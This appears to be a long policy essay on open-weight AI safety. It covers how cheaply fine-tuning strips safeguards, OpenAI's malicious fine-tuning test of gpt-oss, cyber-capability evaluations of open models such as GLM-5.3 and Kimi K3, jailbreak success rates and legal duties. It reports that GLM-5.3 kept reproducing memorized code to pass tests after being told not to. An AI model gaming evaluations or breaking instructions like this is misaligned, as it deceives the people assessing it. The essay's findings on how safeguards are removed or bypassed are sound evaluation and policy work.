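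Researchers also lack an agreed way to test how well safeguards resist removal. Some measure an attack in training steps, others in tokens or computing time, and few measure the attacker's effort. Most study only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can weaken its safeguards too. Nobody yet knows which attacks a test must include and which are redundant, and trying them all is impractical. Developers of large open models mostly skip such tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

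The groups described as "inventors" and "outsiders" overlap. Stephen Casper co-led the Deep Ignorance experiments and is also an author of TamperBench. The doubts in Casper and colleagues' review are more credible because they apply to Casper's own work.

### Raising the price

Casper and colleagues accept that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make tampering take more effort than it is worth. At present, defences add very little to an attacker's computing bill. The longest attacks in Deep Ignorance took 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $54 at the median rental price of $1.60 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands.

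The figures for DETER are smaller still. At six operations per parameter for each token, relearning from 2.09 million tokens takes

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or about half a minute on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A twentyfold increase in the attacker's costs sounds impressive, but here it means going from under two seconds to half a minute.

Data could be a more serious obstacle. The public research collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless material. They think a dangerous collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and would need expert help. Data is much more of an obstacle to teaching a model missing knowledge than to removing its refusals, because examples of a model complying are easy to find. Only one person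 has to pay for the data, because once somebody publishes it or the finished model, everyone else can download it. Thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already in circulation.

A weak defence could still help against people who make little effort to remove safeguards, as the Booster result suggests. It could also help people who modify a model without meaning harm, as the filtered biology models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after harmless fine-tuning.

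To show that a defence makes attacks more expensive for a determined attacker, researchers would have to attack defended and undefended copies of the same model and compare the resources needed to make them equally harmful while leaving them equally capable. Zloczower and colleagues' curves do part of this, but they measure the resources in tokens. A convincing test would measure money and expert time, including the cost of data, and would let the attacker choose the method and rewrite the weights first. It would also need to account for other available models, because an attacker won't pay $10,000 to break one model if an equally capable one without the defence is free to download. Data is the hardest part to measure. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't understand well how the effort put into a dangerous dataset affects what a model learns from it.

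## A developer's worst-case test before release

A developer can estimate how dangerous its model might become by attacking it before release, with more skill and computing power than most attackers have. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a test called malicious fine-tuning. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates provide little evidence of what a model can do once somebody has retrained it.

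OpenAI wanted to know whether such training could bring the model to a capability level it calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's safety policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left this out because they judged gpt-oss to be far below High in that area and thought fine-tuning was unlikely to raise it that far.

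### The assumed attacker

The attacker in OpenAI's scenario understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on chips, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Even $1 million would pay for about 290 of the longest SWE-Gym runs at Oracle's price.

Wallace and colleagues used the RL software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, so they probably had better tools than a real attacker would. They still didn't expect a dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL before release.

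Further RL brought the model's refusals of harmful requests close to 0%, and the model kept its general ability. The loss of refusals was unsurprising, since every model in TamperBench also lost its safeguards. The harder question was how much dangerous skill the researchers could add.

### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked on specialist tasks. They then compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with other open models.

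| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web search |

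The released model scored zero on the questions requiring long written answers because it refused to answer any of them. After training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web search and the loss of refusals. Neither requires a seven-figure budget, since removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss could already browse the web. The test therefore suggests that expensive training adds little in biology, but also that an attacker with much less money could get most of the improvement.

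OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material before pre-training and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. The halving seems to have made little difference, because o4-mini, which had the full amount, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology once the researchers had removed its refusals. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, filtering worked when it removed nearly all the relevant text. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the missing biology text back, but they also list this among the things that could make the model more dangerous than their test showed.

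Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the test, describes o3 as close to that threshold. The model had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. In July 2025, the month before the gpt-oss study came out, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology.

### Cybersecurity

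For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on these rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance, and stayed below o3's.

The researchers also built five simulated computer networks. In one, the agent had to exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move from machine to machine. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on these networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five.

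The two changes that helped in biology didn't help here. The original model had never refused a request in OpenAI's cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Three other ways of improving the model added at most four percentage points.

Retrying raises the model's success rate, but slowly. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably couldn't.

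Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because of problems that would hurt any agent. It misunderstood time limits, waited for slow commands, made mistakes in its tool calls, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. They concluded that the model lacked general agent skill more than knowledge of hacking. Because gpt-oss had already been through a lot of general agent training, they weren't surprised that a little more training on cyber tasks changed almost nothing.

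If that is right, a better general agent would be better at hacking even if nobody trained it to hack. General agents have improved a lot since August 2025. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares six open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks in a computer terminal. They scored between 51.3% and 82.7%, and the best, GLM 5.2, came within two points of the closed model Claude Fable 5.

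The malicious training could also work better on a stronger starting model, because that model would sometimes break into a simulated network, giving RL a success to reinforce. OpenAI's cyber result is therefore good evidence about gpt-oss and the models of its time, but poor evidence about what the same training would do to an open model from late 2026.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on comparing it with other models. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology, and absolute risk is the total danger the model poses. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do so little once the weights are public. That reasoning is odd, because a developer that can't withdraw a model has at least as much reason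 to worry about its absolute risk.

Marginal risk is still a serious argument for releasing gpt-oss. If OpenAI had withheld it, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-R1, and only legitimate users would have lost much. But this argument holds only if the alternatives are as easy to use. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b, which can run on one chip. Two models with the same score can differ a lot in how many people can run and retrain them, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't include this.

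They also warn that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model beats the best earlier one by three points on a test of dangerous capability. After eight releases the best score has risen by 24 points, yet each developer could truthfully say it had added very little. The baseline for comparison can't go back down, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability, and releasing them safely would then probably require new methods.

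### How far to trust the result

OpenAI designed and ran the test, decided what would count as dangerous, and then released the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model had not reached High. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because the training took so many resources.

METR, one of those assessors, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judges that OpenAI carried out five of those. For example, METR had asked for more checks on the test of errors in laboratory procedures, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version after finding that the old one inflated scores.

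OpenAI only partly met the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't reveal what they were or why it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the trained model mostly scored below o3, but they can't check either model against those thresholds.

The review had other limits. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

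The other open models didn't get the same training, which weakens the comparison, but correcting this would probably strengthen OpenAI's case. If malicious fine-tuning would have raised Kimi K2's scores too, then gpt-oss added even less risk than the study suggests. The omission is a bigger problem for judging absolute risk. Without that training, nobody knew how dangerous the models already in circulation could become, so a low marginal risk isn't very reassuring.

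The training data were also small and incomplete. They included many cryptography puzzles but no newly discovered flaws in real software. The agent had only basic tools, although other researchers have improved cyber agents by giving them specialist software or splitting the work among several agents. For these reasons, the study probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

The results are a lower limit on the worst case, since they show what one skilled team could do with the data and methods it had in 2025. Attackers can apply the training methods, tools and data of 2026 or 2030 to the weights OpenAI published in 2025. METR also points out that the test assumed an attacker with limited resources. A biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

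Even so, this is much better evidence than a refusal test. The researchers tried to make their model dangerous with some of the best RL software available, reported where they succeeded, and published enough detail for others to criticize their work.

### Who has repeated the test

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open model requires malicious fine-tuning, which is "currently uncommon in practice". In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four evaluation practices for open models and review 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

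Thinking Machines has come closest to repeating the test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company concluded that the altered models gave no new help with these tasks and stayed comparable to existing open models, but it did not publish scores. It also gave four outside organizations early access, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in the same fields.

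Thinking Machines describes removing refusals, but not using RL to make the models more capable of harm. OpenAI's results suggest that this omission matters more in cybersecurity than in biology. Removing refusals accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so a test that only removes refusals may capture a good part of the danger there. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and it is unclear what further training would add. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, so it has enough general skill for this to be worth testing.

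Thinking Machines itself treats the matter as unsettled. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating worst-case and marginal risk among the problems it wants researchers to work on. According to the announcement, one advantage of malicious fine-tuning is that it can distinguish abilities a model lacks from abilities that safety training has only hidden.

Meta decided against a worst-case test for Code World Model, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed that the user is an expert, which is safer because non-experts can download a model that an expert has modified.

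Meta compared its model with three other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and found that it generally did no better. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and gpt-oss solved 11. But Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to solve a challenge without doing it, possibly because of its safety training, though OpenAI had reported no refusals in its own cyber tests. If some models hold back more than others, comparing the released versions can rank them wrongly. Meta accepts that malicious fine-tuning would give a fuller picture and says it plans to include it in future reports.

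Each release can also change the standard for the next one. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it added little beyond what DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models already offered, and Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the standard for its own release. This did no obvious harm, since Meta's model was no more capable than the others. If each new model were slightly stronger, the same reasoning would produce the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warn about.

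### The November 2026 framework

Developers decide for themselves whether an open model is safe enough to release, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that they have no shared standards for doing so. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues propose a voluntary procedure for open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models available. The researchers work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

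Tse and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning tests a "necessary step" before such a release. They say developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and that auditors need full access to the weights and internal signals. They also want developers to estimate the model's marginal risk by comparing it with existing tools, and to test again after any important change to the training data, training methods or agent abilities.

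The results place a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have maliciously fine-tuned | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra protection | Release in stages, or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspend the release |

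The condition for green is strict because it applies to the worst version of the model anyone might make, so a developer can't honestly claim to meet it after testing only refusals. An open model should also reach each danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or close accounts.

Tse and colleagues accept that small risks from successive releases can compound, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But part of their scheme works against this. They recommend the most demanding checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, an open model just as dangerous as last year's could qualify for lighter checks. The red lines should prevent the worst outcomes because they don't depend on what other models can do.

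Placing a model in a zone still requires judgment. The developer has to weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which they could use it and how well society could withstand the harm, and the framework gives no formula for combining these. A developer could follow the whole procedure and outsiders, like METR before them, might still be unable to tell how close the model came to the line.

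Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Z.AI first gave the model to security partners it had vetted, who tested it in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders time to prepare and let the company stop at any point before publishing the weights. The framework's account of the release does not mention a malicious fine-tuning test.

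## What has been measured in released open models

Few developers test the most dangerous versions that someone could make of their open models, but several outside groups test the models as released. Most of this work concerns hacking, where a program can usually check whether an attack succeeded. The tests cover large models that Chinese companies published in 2026, not custom agents built from them, so they measure the ability a model has before anyone modifies it.

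### The gap in months

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI matches an open model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. During that gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model without the same safeguards.

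AISI tested two open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of Z.AI's GLM-5.3), on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with at least ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

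The open models were further behind on long attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an agent that already has access must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI can't tell whether a stalled agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep following a long plan. It also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats these results as weaker evidence.

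AISI concludes that recent open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models. Even seven months probably understates how far V4-Pro trails, given its performance on the simulated network.

Open models were much cheaper to run:

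| | Closed model | Open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

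An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This saves money on the short tasks V4-Pro solves reliably, but not on a network it can't get through. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its simulated networks are easier to attack than well-protected real ones, because they have no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

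### Kimi K3 and the newest closed models

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, did not repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint work by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model with the best US models of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact benchmark scores.

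| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that could run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives the model a version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and the patch for a known flaw in it. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns points for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading memory it shouldn't have access to. This is how Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any exploits of the most serious kind.

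Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 can therefore carry out the attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate closely how often it would succeed. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

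The security company Irregular reached a similar view after running Kimi K3 on its own hardware. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, says Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but never finished a scenario.

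A gap of four to seven months and a score less than half that of the best models can both be right, because they come from comparisons with different closed models. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026, while the joint evaluation compared Kimi K3 with the newest ones, which came after the jump in April. When closed models improve quickly, an open model can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grows. Defenders need the gap in months to plan their work, but the difference in scores is more useful for judging whether open models can already do the worst things that closed ones can.

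Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general ability would imply. The Decoder suggests this could be because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on the accusation being true. A simpler possibility is that Moonshot gave the model less practice at hacking.

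### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model kept GLM-5.2's base and that every gain came from post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pre-training. Z.AI trained the model on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.AI built the training environments and the programs that graded the model's attempts.

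Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). CAISI had measured 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, so an open model had come close to the April jump about four months later, though the two scores come from different testers.

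OpenAI's earlier attempt to train gpt-oss to hack achieved almost nothing, and its researchers blamed the model's weak general skills as an agent. Z.AI started from a much stronger agent and got a large improvement without a new base model. A small team probably couldn't do the same with a 320-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't need to, because Z.AI published the weights.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in public software, the model could often compare the altered code with the original, which it had memorized. Memorized code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.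 Such a test can exaggerate the danger, because an attacker looking for unknown flaws has no clean copy to compare against. Closed models also use memorized code in these tests, so the comparison between open and closed models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Further training that rewarded only correct answers would also reward such a model for breaking the rule.

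Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index, which combines several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Its cyber figure is newer than AISI's range of four to seven months and falls at the top of it, but the two groups used different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again.

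### Safeguards in the released versions

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint evaluation. AISI similarly found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but did it when the testers asked again.

The evidence on GLM-5.2 seems contradictory. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But CAISI found that it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a published trick for getting around refusals.

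The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that all 30 of its requests stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning any intent to harm, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. If SaferAI's tasks were similarly neutral, the two results agree. GLM-5.2 reacts to a stated bad intention, which an attacker can easily leave out. The fine-tuning experiments showed the same weakness, since refusals in chat did not reliably predict what an agent would do with its tools.

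SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. That comparison needs some caution because Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI also found a wide gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and 70.5%.

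The refusals by Opus 4.7 matter more than the exact gap in ability. CAISI and AISI switched off the companies' server-side protections when testing the US models, to measure ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the protections on. For someone who wants to attack a network, a weaker model that always cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses, so the lag in ability overstates how far open models are behind as tools for misuse. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos drew the same distinction between capability and risk when speaking to reporters.

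Z.AI did more for GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks for safety tests. According to Baptista and Chen, it also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and Irregular saw no refusals in its 13 scenarios. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI, but Irregular's result is consistent with their finding about GLM-5.3.

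All these tests left the refusal training in place. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because people who host an open model themselves can remove its refusals altogether.

### Modified copies and who can run them

Transformer reports that one popular hosting site has thousands of open models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. The number of distinct models is probably smaller, because uploaders often post the same model in several sizes and formats. The count also doesn't show how many people run these models or why. Some users are security researchers, and others want fiction or frank medical information that an ordinary model refuses to write.

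Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the responses gave real assistance, beyond what an ordinary search would find. The two tested models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Safety varied widely among ordinary open models, and openness didn't determine how safe a model was. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Here too, the user's stated purpose mattered. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a wish to cause harm and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

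The test was a pilot covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organization had identified. Each request was a single message with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more help. The test also involved no tools, and a model that agrees to help with an attack may still be useless as an agent. The two altered models are too few to represent the thousands in circulation.

Hardware limits who can run the most capable open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. GLM-5.3 is far smaller but still needs several such chips. Few individuals own that much equipment, but they can rent it, and a company could host an altered copy for anyone with an account. Small teams can rarely afford to retrain models of this size, so their custom agents are mostly much weaker than the models in AISI's and CAISI's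 tests.

### Known harm

There appears to be no confirmed public case of serious harm caused by an agent made by applying RL to an open model. There is also little documented misuse of modified open models in general, and most of the evidence concerns what the models could do or which requests they would comply with.

Harm involving AI in general is better documented. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was of practical help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures can't be used as a count of harm from modified open models, because they cover AI tools of every kind, and a tool's link to an attack doesn't establish that the attacker would have failed without it.

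In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, running on closed models, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was one of the year's most prominent AI-run attacks. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, which is the best-documented use of an open model during a real attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

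The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that custom open agents are harmless. Nobody keeps records of misuse for a model on a private machine. The victim of an intrusion sees the damage and perhaps some of the attacker's code, which seldom shows which model wrote it, let alone how that model was trained. If investigators could trace one in ten such incidents to a custom open agent, and five had happened, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none had been traced.

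The same reasoning is somewhat reassuring about the worst outcomes. Investigators would put far more effort into an attack that shut down hospitals or killed many people than into an ordinary theft, so a series of such attacks would probably have left some trace. It is less reassuring about the newest models, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months by early December 2026, and prosecutions often reveal an attacker's methods months or years after the attack.

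## What the law asks of those who release or modify open models

As of early December 2026, a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells the result has few duties under AI law anywhere. The rules on models apply mainly to the companies that trained them from scratch, and the demanding rules apply only to the largest models. A small firm's duties depend mostly on how people use its agent.

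| | Who is covered | What triggers duties | What a small modifier must do | Who enforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, rules for models | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | About 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for safety duties | Nothing, unless it uses more than a third of the original training compute | European Commission |
| EU, rules for systems | Firms that sell or use AI products | The use, such as hiring or contact with the public | Disclose that the agent is AI; far more for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
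| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | Close to California's test, from January 2027 | Nothing | State authorities |
| US federal review | Companies that volunteer, reportedly not for US open-weight models | None | Nothing | Nobody |
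| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Offering the service | Follow content rules, and often pass a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A company that puts either on the EU market under its own name is the provider, wherever the company is based.

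EU duties for providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute, so almost any model worth turning into an agent will qualify.

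The provider has to write technical documentation for the authorities and a separate set for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. This last duty has little effect once the developer publishes the weights.

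A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Unless it designates gpt-oss-120b, at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI has no safety duties for that model under these rules. OpenAI chose to run its worst-case test on it, but another developer could release a similar model in the EU without running such a test.

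In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the text on EUR-Lex leaves the articles on systemic risk and model providers' duties unchanged.

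### The exemption for open models

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk. An exempt provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because the published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that allows only research disqualifies the model, as does one that requires companies with very many users to sign a separate agreement. A developer can still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety without losing the exemption. Such a term gives the developer grounds to sue someone who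 trains the model to attack networks, though it would first have to identify that person.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't say who is responsible for a model after somebody else fine-tunes it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap with a rule of thumb. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if

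compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training is 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2.35 an hour. Reaching that threshold through RL would cost more, because chips are idle for much of RL training.

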